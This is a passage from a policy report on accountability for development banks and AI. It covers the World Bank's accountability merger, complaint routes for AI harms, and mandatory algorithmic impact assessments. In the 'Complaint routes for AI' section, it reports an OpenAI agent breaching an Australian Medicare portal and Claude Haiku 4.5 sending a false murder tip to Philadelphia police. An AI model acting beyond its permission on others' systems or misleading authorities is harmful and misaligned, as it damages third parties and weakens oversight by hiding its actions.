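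Critics worry most about independence. Bretton Woods Project's *World Bank accountability mechanisms merger* (2026) quotes law professor Danny Bradlow, who argues that investigators must report only to the board and that management must have no say over their work. The task force's final report became public only after the vote. More than 50 organisations have asked for civil society to take part in choosing the new head, as CAO's rules have long required.

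The merger also leaves unclear which powers the new office will inherit. CAO's head could open an investigation without a complaint, which matters where people are too frightened to sign one, whereas the Inspection Panel generally had to wait for a request. CAO could also monitor a case until it was satisfied. The Panel could not check action plans until 2020, and then only in certain cases and with the board's approval. "Non-regression" could mean that every complainant benefits from the stronger version of each power, or only that nobody gets less than the Panel offered. The Bank had not written the new rules when it approved the merger.

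Later in June, the board overruled CAO's finding that the IFC broke its own policies when it invested in Cambodian microfinance (small loans to poor people), according to Bank Information Center's *Statement on the World Bank Group Board's Interference with Independent Accountability* (2026). The decision made the critics' argument much stronger, and it meant the IFC did not have to draw up a plan for borrowers who had lost land or gone hungry. CAO's head resigned. Accountability Counsel's *World Bank Board Destroys Trust in Its Accountability System* (2026) asked the board for a detailed explanation and an action plan.

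Both statements come from organisations that support complainants. A board may have good reasons to reject an investigator's conclusion, but it should publish them when it does. An office that reports to the board is independent of the managers it investigates but not of the board itself, which approved the investments and is responsible for the institution's reputation.

### Complaint routes for AI

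AI has no equivalent of CAO. Someone harmed by an AI system can complain to the company or a regulator, or go to court, and each route works best for a different kind of person.

The company's own complaint channel is the quickest. A user can report a bad answer in a few seconds, and engineers can sometimes fix the fault the same day. But it serves users, and the people harmed may never have used the product. Unless the company publishes what it does with the reports, nobody outside can tell whether they lead to anything.

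In June 2026 an OpenAI agent breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The Australian government did not find out until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The prime minister described the direct effects as minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable".

In July, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website for information about unsolved murders. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip...* (2026) reported that the tip was marked as spam, and that the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". If detectives had believed the tip, they might have questioned an innocent person about a murder.

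The fishers at Mundra could see the power plant, but the police could see only a tip, which did not have to reveal that an AI model had written it. The proof was in Anthropic's records. Until September, the police did not know they had anything to complain about, so a complaints office would have been useless to them. The developer of an AI agent therefore has to tell the people affected before they can use any other route to a remedy.

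Both companies eventually disclosed a good deal. OpenAI had published 19 cases of misbehaviour by its agents by mid-October, most of them from May or June. Anthropic announced in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) that it had suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. That is a faster change in practice than the IFC obtained at Mundra in five years. But the companies decided what to disclose and when, and an incident report gives the people affected no way to dispute the account or ask for compensation.

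Notification laws cover some harms better than others. Under European data protection law, an organisation that discovers a leak of personal data normally has 72 hours to tell the authority, unless the leak is unlikely to put anyone at risk. It must also tell the people concerned if the risk to them is high. California's SB 53 gives large AI developers 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the state, rather than to the person harmed. The definition centres on deaths, injuries and catastrophic risks, so it probably excludes a false tip in a spam folder.

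Without waiting for new laws, developers could adopt a rule that they tell the owner within 72 hours of discovering that a model has acted on someone else's system. They would also need to search their records regularly for such actions, because otherwise the 72 hours would start only when someone happened to find one.

Regulators can investigate and impose fines, but they are not always required to answer complainants. Article 85 of the EU AI Act lets anyone who suspects a breach of the Act complain to a national authority, which must take the complaint into account in its supervision, but the article does not entitle that person to a remedy. For general-purpose models, only companies that build products on the model have a specific right under the Act to complain to the EU's AI Office.

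Courts can order a company to hand over documents and pay damages, which no accountability mechanism can do. AI companies also lack the immunity that protected the IFC. But a claimant has to show what the model did and that it caused the harm, usually with evidence that the company holds, so few people will sue unless their loss is large.

### Could one body handle complaints about every developer?

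Suppose ten companies' chatbots give the same wrong advice about a tax credit, and 300,000 people lose US$40 each. The total loss is US$12 million, but nobody will go to court over US$40. If one person in a thousand complains, each company might receive 30 complaints and treat them as isolated errors. A shared complaints body would receive all 300. It could also accept complaints from people who don't know which company's model was involved, and identify the company itself.

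The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's complaint system is a precedent for receiving and handling complaints. It forwards them to banks and other companies, gives the companies a deadline to respond and publishes many of the complaints. Erie Meyer, a former chief technologist of the bureau, helped to design the system. *Complaints.gov* (Meyer, 2025) proposes a modern version of this kind of infrastructure for the United States.

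The body would receive far more complaints than development banks do. If a billion people use AI every week and one in a million complains each week, it would get 1,000 complaints a week, or 52,000 a year. The 16 mechanisms in Accountability Counsel's study received 2,270 in almost three decades. People could also use AI to write thousands of false complaints about a competitor. The body would have to pass most complaints to the companies with a deadline, look for clusters, and keep its investigators for severe cases and large patterns. Severity should come first here too. Otherwise, 300 complaints about a tax credit would take priority over one from a woman whose violent husband used a model to find her.

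For some diffuse harms, even a good investigator could not determine who owes what to whom. If AI-written articles gradually make local news less reliable, no resident can prove a personal loss, and no single developer caused the decline. CAO reached a similar conclusion about the combined pollution at Mundra, and suggested that governments, banks, industries and residents work together on a regional programme. A complaints body could recommend a shared remedy for AI harms, such as a fund that all the developers pay into. The body would need the power to collect the money, because each company could truthfully say that the others together had contributed more to the harm.

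The World Bank merger illustrates a risk of having a single complaints office. Complainants can find one office more easily, but its owners can weaken it with a single vote. Developers should pay for a shared body without controlling its board, and the board should not be able to cancel a finding without publishing its reasons. The body should be able to start its own investigations, because people cannot complain about actions they never hear of. It should also be able to order a company to keep its records, because a developer can retire a model within months and delete the logs, leaving the complainant with no evidence.

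Nobody has built such a body, so any estimate of its costs or results is a guess. A small trial could begin with unauthorised actions by AI agents. These are easier to trace than bad advice, because the developer can check its logs to see which model acted and when, and the owner of the affected system can confirm what happened. Two or three developers could report every such incident to the same outside office, which would ask the owner what damage the agent had done and check later whether the developer had repaired it.

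## Requiring assessments by law

Developers could decline to join a trial complaints office, just as most companies have never commissioned an HRIA. A legislature or government can make such measures compulsory. New York City already has mandatory rules for hiring software, as does the Canadian government for its automated decisions, and from 2028 an Illinois law will require yearly audits of the largest AI developers. The results so far are mixed, for reasons researchers in another field had identified before anyone tried to regulate algorithms.

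### How a duty turns into a form

Congress banned discrimination at work in the Civil Rights Act of 1964 but left the word "discrimination" largely undefined, so employers had to decide how to comply. The sociologist Lauren Edelman, who studied their responses for decades, found that they wrote anti-discrimination policies, opened equal opportunity offices and set up internal complaint procedures. Some of these offices had real influence over hiring and promotion, while others existed mostly in name, and an outsider could hardly tell them apart. The offices that existed mostly in name are examples of symbolic compliance, which means showing signs of obeying a law without doing much of what it was meant to achieve.

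Personnel managers and lawyers told each other that the law required such offices and procedures, and judges gradually came to agree. In *When Organizations Rule* (2011), Edelman and four colleagues examined a random sample of 1,024 federal court opinions on job discrimination from 1965 to 1999. They found that judges became more willing over time to infer from the mere presence of a complaint procedure that an employer had not discriminated. Employers had thus helped write the standard by which courts judged them. This could happen without a conspiracy because the law was vague and firms had to decide how to comply long before any court clarified it.

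In *An Institutional View of Algorithmic Impact Assessments* (2021), the law professor Andrew Selbst argues that any law has to leave a company some discretion, because only the company knows how its system works, and that the company will use that discretion to limit its legal risk and launch on time. For example, if a law requires an assessment of "fairness", engineers might choose a measure that their software already calculates, and consultants might copy it for other clients. A few years later, an expert might tell a court that using this measure is normal practice.

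Selbst still supports mandatory assessments. He expects them to do poorly at making firms address harms early, but better at producing records that regulators can learn from, because this does not require every firm to cooperate fully. Even a half-hearted assessment can therefore help lawmakers write the next law, if someone outside the company can read it.

Jacob Metcalf and colleagues add that a law can go wrong as soon as it defines an "impact". In *Governing Algorithmic Systems with Impact Assessments* (Watkins, Moss and colleagues, 2021), the same team describes impacts as stand-ins for harms that institutions can measure and manage. Suppose a welfare office's system wrongly refuses a claimant, who then loses her home. If the assessment measures the impact as an error rate, the software supplier is accountable. If it counts days without payment, the managers who run the appeals are accountable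 too. If it does neither, nobody is accountable for the eviction, even though the office has completed its assessment.

Watkins and colleagues use a standard account of accountability with five parts: someone who must explain the system, a forum that judges the explanation, a defined relationship between the two, criteria, and consequences. They compared documents and critiques from five older kinds of assessment, including HRIA, but did not measure results, so their work is more useful for understanding how an assessment can miss a harm than for estimating how often this happens.

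### Writing, publishing, checking and acting

"Mandatory impact assessments" could mean that an organisation must write an assessment, publish it, have an outsider check it, or act on its findings. The table compares six sets of rules.

| Rules | Write | Publish | Outside check | Act on the findings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU data protection assessment | Yes | No | By the authority, if a high risk remains | Consult the authority before going ahead |
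| Canada's federal directive | Yes | Yes | Expert review above the lowest risk level | Add safeguards as the score rises |
| New York City's Local Law 144 | Yes, yearly | Summary | Independent auditor | No duty |
| Dutch pilots | Voluntary | No duty | No duty | No duty |
| EU fundamental rights impact assessment (FRIA) | Yes | Summary, from public authorities | An authority receives it but need not approve it | Plan what to do if the risks occur |
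| Illinois SB 315 | Yes | Yes, with redactions | Independent auditor, yearly | Follow the developer's own framework |

The first duty can be powerful by itself if someone can stop a project until the assessment is good enough. Under the National Environmental Policy Act, American courts have halted federal projects because agencies had studied their effects badly. Once the study is adequate, the agency may choose a harmful option. The Supreme Court said in 1989 that the Act prohibits "uninformed—rather than unwise—agency action". None of the AI rules in the table expressly gives affected people a similar right to stop a system.

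### Canada's questionnaire

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, which took effect in 2019, is an internal government rule rather than a statute. It binds federal departments that use software to make decisions about people or to help officials make them. Before launching a system, a department must complete an online questionnaire of more than 100 questions and publish the results.

The answers produce a score that places the system on one of four levels. Systems at level II and above need a review by at least one qualified expert. At levels III and IV, a human has to make the final decision, and a level IV system also needs approval from the Treasury Board, the cabinet committee that oversees government administration.

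Skoric, Sileno and Ghebreab's *Human rights in AI impact assessment* dismisses the original tool as a tick-the-box exercise with no clear or compulsory process around it. The criticism is fair to the questionnaire, which the department fills in about itself, but it underrates the directive, which requires the department to act when the score is high. Few other rules on AI assessment tie a result to an action so directly.

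The scoring is also the directive's weak point. If a department earns at least 80% of the points available for safeguards, its risk score falls by 15%. A system with a risk score of 55%, for example, is on level III. With enough safeguards, its score drops to 46.75%, which moves it to level II, where the software may make final decisions by itself. The deduction is reasonable in principle because real safeguards reduce risk, but the department that wants to save staff time also awards the points.

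Coverage is harder to judge. In April 2024, researchers led by Joanna Redden at Western University released a register of 303 automated tools in Canadian government, about 95% of them federal. They compiled it from news reports, parliamentary documents and access-to-information requests. At the time, the government had published 18 assessments. These figures suggest that the published assessments left out most of the government's use of automation. They do not give a compliance rate, because the directive excludes many older systems, research projects and tools that play no part in decisions about people.

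The directive may have led departments to keep a human in charge of decisions that they would otherwise have automated. The published forms are not enough to confirm this, because they list a department's answers and scores but seldom what it would have done without the directive.

### New York's missing audits

In July 2023, New York City began enforcing Local Law 144, which covers software that scores or ranks job applicants. An employer may use such a tool only if an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. The employer must also post a summary of the results on its website and tell applicants who live in the city about the tool at least ten business days before using it.

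The auditor calculates an "impact ratio" for each sex, race and ethnic group, and for combinations of them. Suppose a tool selects 300 of 1,000 men and 210 of 1,000 women. The selection rates are 30% and 21%, so the ratio for women is 21 ÷ 30 = 0.70. American regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.80 as a warning sign. The employer has to publish this ratio, but the local law does not require the employer to fix the tool or stop using it. Ordinary discrimination law still applies, so an employer with a low ratio has a good reason not to publicize it.

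An employer may not have to comply, because the city's rules cover a hiring tool only if its output is the sole factor in a decision, outweighs every other factor, or overrules a human's conclusion. Employers judge for themselves whether they use a tool in any of these ways, and a recruiter who calls the score "one consideration among several" can conclude that the law does not apply.

For *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues, including Metcalf, had 155 students search the websites of 391 employers for the documents the law requires. The students found 18 audit reports, from fewer than 5% of the employers, and 13 notices to applicants. The researchers could not tell whether an employer without a report had broken the law, used no such software, or decided that its software fell outside the rules, a condition they called "null compliance". Nearly all the audits they found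 reported ratios above 0.80. The tools may have been fair, or employers with worse results may have chosen not to publish them.

In December 2025, the state comptroller, Thomas DiNapoli, published an audit of the city's enforcement. The responsible city department relied on complaints and had received two in about two years. When the comptroller's staff called the city's helpline to ask about hiring software, operators misdirected three quarters of the calls. The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one violation. The state auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations.

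Those 17 are only potential violations, but differences of opinion can't explain a gap this large. Complaints were bound to be a poor source of information, because rejected applicants rarely know that software scored them, and the notice that should tell them is one of the documents employers were not posting. Fines run up to US$500 for a first violation and US$1,500 for later ones, and each day of use counts separately. A year of violations, if detected, could in theory cost an employer more than half a million dollars.

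### What Dutch civil servants ran into

The Dutch government paid for IAMA, a human rights assessment of algorithms, after tax officials wrongly accused thousands of families of childcare benefit fraud, partly using risk-scoring software. About 20 public institutions were due to try it in 2023. Skoric and colleagues interviewed 15 people developing or assessing AI in Dutch public bodies, including some who had taken part in the early IAMA pilots.

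The teams found IAMA useful for starting discussions about law and ethics. But the questionnaire took much longer than planned, even after training, and participants wanted a skilled facilitator to keep the discussion moving. Legal and privacy officers joined late. Data scientists found the questions vague because IAMA covered bias without giving a way to measure it. Teams got stuck on questions such as whether to prefer a slightly less effective system that intruded less on people's rights. The institutions also had no process for involving outsiders.

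The most serious problem was that the assessment did not specify who should answer such questions or make the final decision. In most of the other cases Skoric and colleagues studied, it was also sometimes unclear who could decide whether a system went ahead. One large city had written clear roles into its guidance and wanted politically sensitive systems to go to elected officials, but this did not always happen.

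Fifteen interviews with staff cannot establish whether IAMA changed any system, and nobody interviewed the people the systems affected. IAMA also had no clear legal basis, so the pilots are evidence about carrying out an assessment, not about requiring one by law. They are still a useful warning, because these civil servants had volunteered and a legal duty would give the same questionnaire to people who had not.

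### The EU's fundamental rights impact assessment

The EU AI Act began as a product safety law. As Mantelero (2024) explains in *The Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) in the AI Act*, the European Parliament added the FRIA because the Commission had promised to protect fundamental rights in its proposal but had not properly built them into the risk rules. Parliament also proposed a duty to involve affected people, but negotiators removed it.

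Article 27 applies to organisations that use high-risk AI, not those that build it. It covers public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and any company that uses AI to judge people's creditworthiness or to assess risks and set prices for life and health insurance. Systems that manage critical infrastructure are exempt. The welfare office would need a FRIA for its screening system. A private retailer that uses AI to reject job applicants would not need one, although the Act also counts that use as high-risk.

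Before first use, the organisation must describe six things:

1. the process in which it will use the system;
2. how long and how often it will use it;
3. the categories of people likely to be affected;
4. the specific risks of harm to them;
5. how humans will oversee the system;
6. what it will do if the risks occur, including its arrangements for complaints.

The organisation then sends a completed template to the national market surveillance authority, the regulator that checks products already on sale, but doesn't have to wait for an answer. A public authority must also put a summary of the findings in an EU database, while a bank or insurer doesn't have to. Summaries for police and migration uses go in a section closed to the public. In similar cases, an organisation may rely on an earlier FRIA or on an assessment by the system's supplier, so many town halls could file the same supplier's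 text.

Penalties for an office that skips its FRIA are uncertain and will depend mostly on national law. The 2024 Act lists the breaches that carry fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million. The list includes the general duties of users in Article 26 but not the FRIA in Article 27.

The duty was to start on 2 August 2026, but an amending law that came into force six days earlier postponed it. The European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) records that members approved the amendments in June by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions. According to Leaseurope, a trade association for the leasing industry, the high-risk rules now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into products. The FRIA applies only to stand-alone systems, so the duty starts in December 2027,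 sixteen months later than planned.

The *Digital Omnibus on AI*, as adopted (European Parliament and Council of the EU, 2026), also makes the FRIA easier to complete. The official template must let organisations refer to the relevant sections of their data protection assessment or copy parts of it. This saves an office from describing the same software twice, but it could also encourage the office to treat the FRIA as an appendix to a document about personal data, which may not cover evictions.

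Lawmakers justified the delay by saying that technical standards and national authorities were not ready, which had made compliance a heavier burden than expected. *The AI Omnibus* (2026), by the digital rights network EDRi, calls the law a rollback of safeguards "before they even apply". ECNL's *AI Omnibus* warns that suppliers will rush non-compliant systems to market before the new date. They have a reason to, because the 2024 Act mostly exempts systems already on the market when the rules start, unless their design changes significantly. Public authorities have until August 2030 to make older systems comply.

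Suppliers must meet detailed technical requirements, so missing standards are a better excuse for them than for a welfare office, which has to write down whom its system might harm and could do that today. Nobody will know for at least another year whether the FRIA changes any decisions.

### The Illinois audit

Governor JB Pritzker signed Illinois Senate Bill 315 on 6 July 2026. According to Capitol News Illinois, it is the first American law to require yearly outside audits of AI developers. It applies to developers that have annual revenue above US$500 million and build very large models, and the audits start in January 2028.

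The Illinois *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires each developer to publish a safety framework and follow it. An auditor reports whether the developer has "substantially complied", explains any material deviations, and assesses the company's internal controls. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. It must also describe what kind of information it redacted and why, as far as the reason for secrecy allows.

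The auditor gets access to all materials reasonably necessary for the work, including unredacted versions of what the developer publishes. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result. However, the developer chooses and pays the auditor, much as polluting plants did in Gujarat, and the audit rules don't provide for a second auditor to repeat the checks. Even the state agency and the attorney general are entitled only to a redacted report.

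A bigger limitation is that the auditor checks whether the company followed a framework that the company wrote itself. The law lists ten topics that a framework must cover, including thresholds for dangerous capabilities, but does not set the thresholds. A vague framework is hard to violate, as is also true under California's SB 53. If the framework says only that the company "may delay" a model that gives expert help with a chemical weapon, the company can release such a model and the auditor can truthfully report that it complied.

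The framework also covers only catastrophic risk, which the law defines as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over US$1 billion in damage. The audit would not cover a model that wrongly cut off 10,000 people's benefits.

Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), a law firm's note to clients, points out that only the attorney general can enforce the Illinois law. Penalties are at most US$1 million for a first violation and US$3 million for later ones, or 0.2% and 0.6% of annual revenue for the smallest company covered. The firm also expects a shortage of auditors, because accounting firms lack expertise in AI safety and many safety researchers have never done a formal audit.

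Two September measures in California may help with the shortage. StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026) reports that one creates a framework for independent verification organisations and the other creates a state register of AI auditors. In Europe, developers that sign the code of practice for general-purpose AI already commit to having qualified outsiders evaluate their models, as Charnock and colleagues note, but signing is voluntary.

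### Are mandates worth it?

A legal requirement can reach organisations that would never volunteer for an assessment. No Canadian department would have commissioned a full HRIA of ordinary office software, yet several have published assessments of such systems. But a law can produce fewer assessments than its scope suggests. New York's law applied to every employer in the city with a covered tool, and the students still found only 18 audits. Illinois's law should reach more of the companies it covers, because officials can identify a company with US$500 million in revenue and a very large model without asking how much weight it gives to a score, as they would under New York's law.

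Mandates also make results comparable. Two consultants can describe the same mine in ways that no reader could compare, but every New York auditor uses the same formula, so applicants could compare employers' ratios if enough employers published them. Laws also set minimum requirements. A developer can drop a voluntary promise whenever a competitor gets ahead, as some have done. Under the Illinois law, it can still weaken its framework, but it must publish the change and a justification within 30 days, and it cannot drop the audit.

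Opponents are right that assessments require more resources than legislators tend to assume. The EU's lawmakers acknowledged this, and the Dutch teams overran their schedules. If six officials each spend three days on a questionnaire for each system, a town with five systems spends 90 working days that could have gone to fixing the worst one. Cost is a much weaker objection to the Illinois audit, because even a US$5 million audit would take no more than 1% of any covered company's revenue.

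The more serious objection is that mandatory assessments become box-ticking, and New York City's law is the best evidence for it. But that law is a weak mandate, because employers interpret its scope for themselves, they have no duty to act on the findings, and the city hardly inspects them. The law's failure is stronger evidence against those choices than against compulsory assessment in general. No AI law with a clear scope and a regulator that actively looks for violations has a comparable record yet, so defenders of mandates cannot point to a success either.

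The last objection is that a law can lock in a method before anyone knows whether it works. New York requires auditors to measure bias by sex, race and ethnicity, but not by age, so an employer can pass with software that rejects nearly everyone over 55. Mantelero calls the lack of a tested way to assess risks to fundamental rights the "elephant in the room" of the AI Act. But leaving the method open is also risky. Nonnecke and Dawson (2021) warn in *Human Rights Implications of Algorithmic Impact Assessments* that assessments with an unclear scope and method could perpetuate the harms they are meant to reduce. The employers Edelman studied benefited from that kind of vagueness.

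Legislators can avoid much of this if the law specifies who must assess, by when, what they must publish and what happens if they don't, while a regulator sets the tests in guidance that it revises every year or so. Canada does something close to this, and has updated its directive several times since 2019 without going back to Parliament. The companies that a regulator supervises will offer to help write the guidance, and they will know more than anyone else involved about how their systems work. Rejected applicants and benefit claimants need to help write it too, or the industry's habits will become the standard again.
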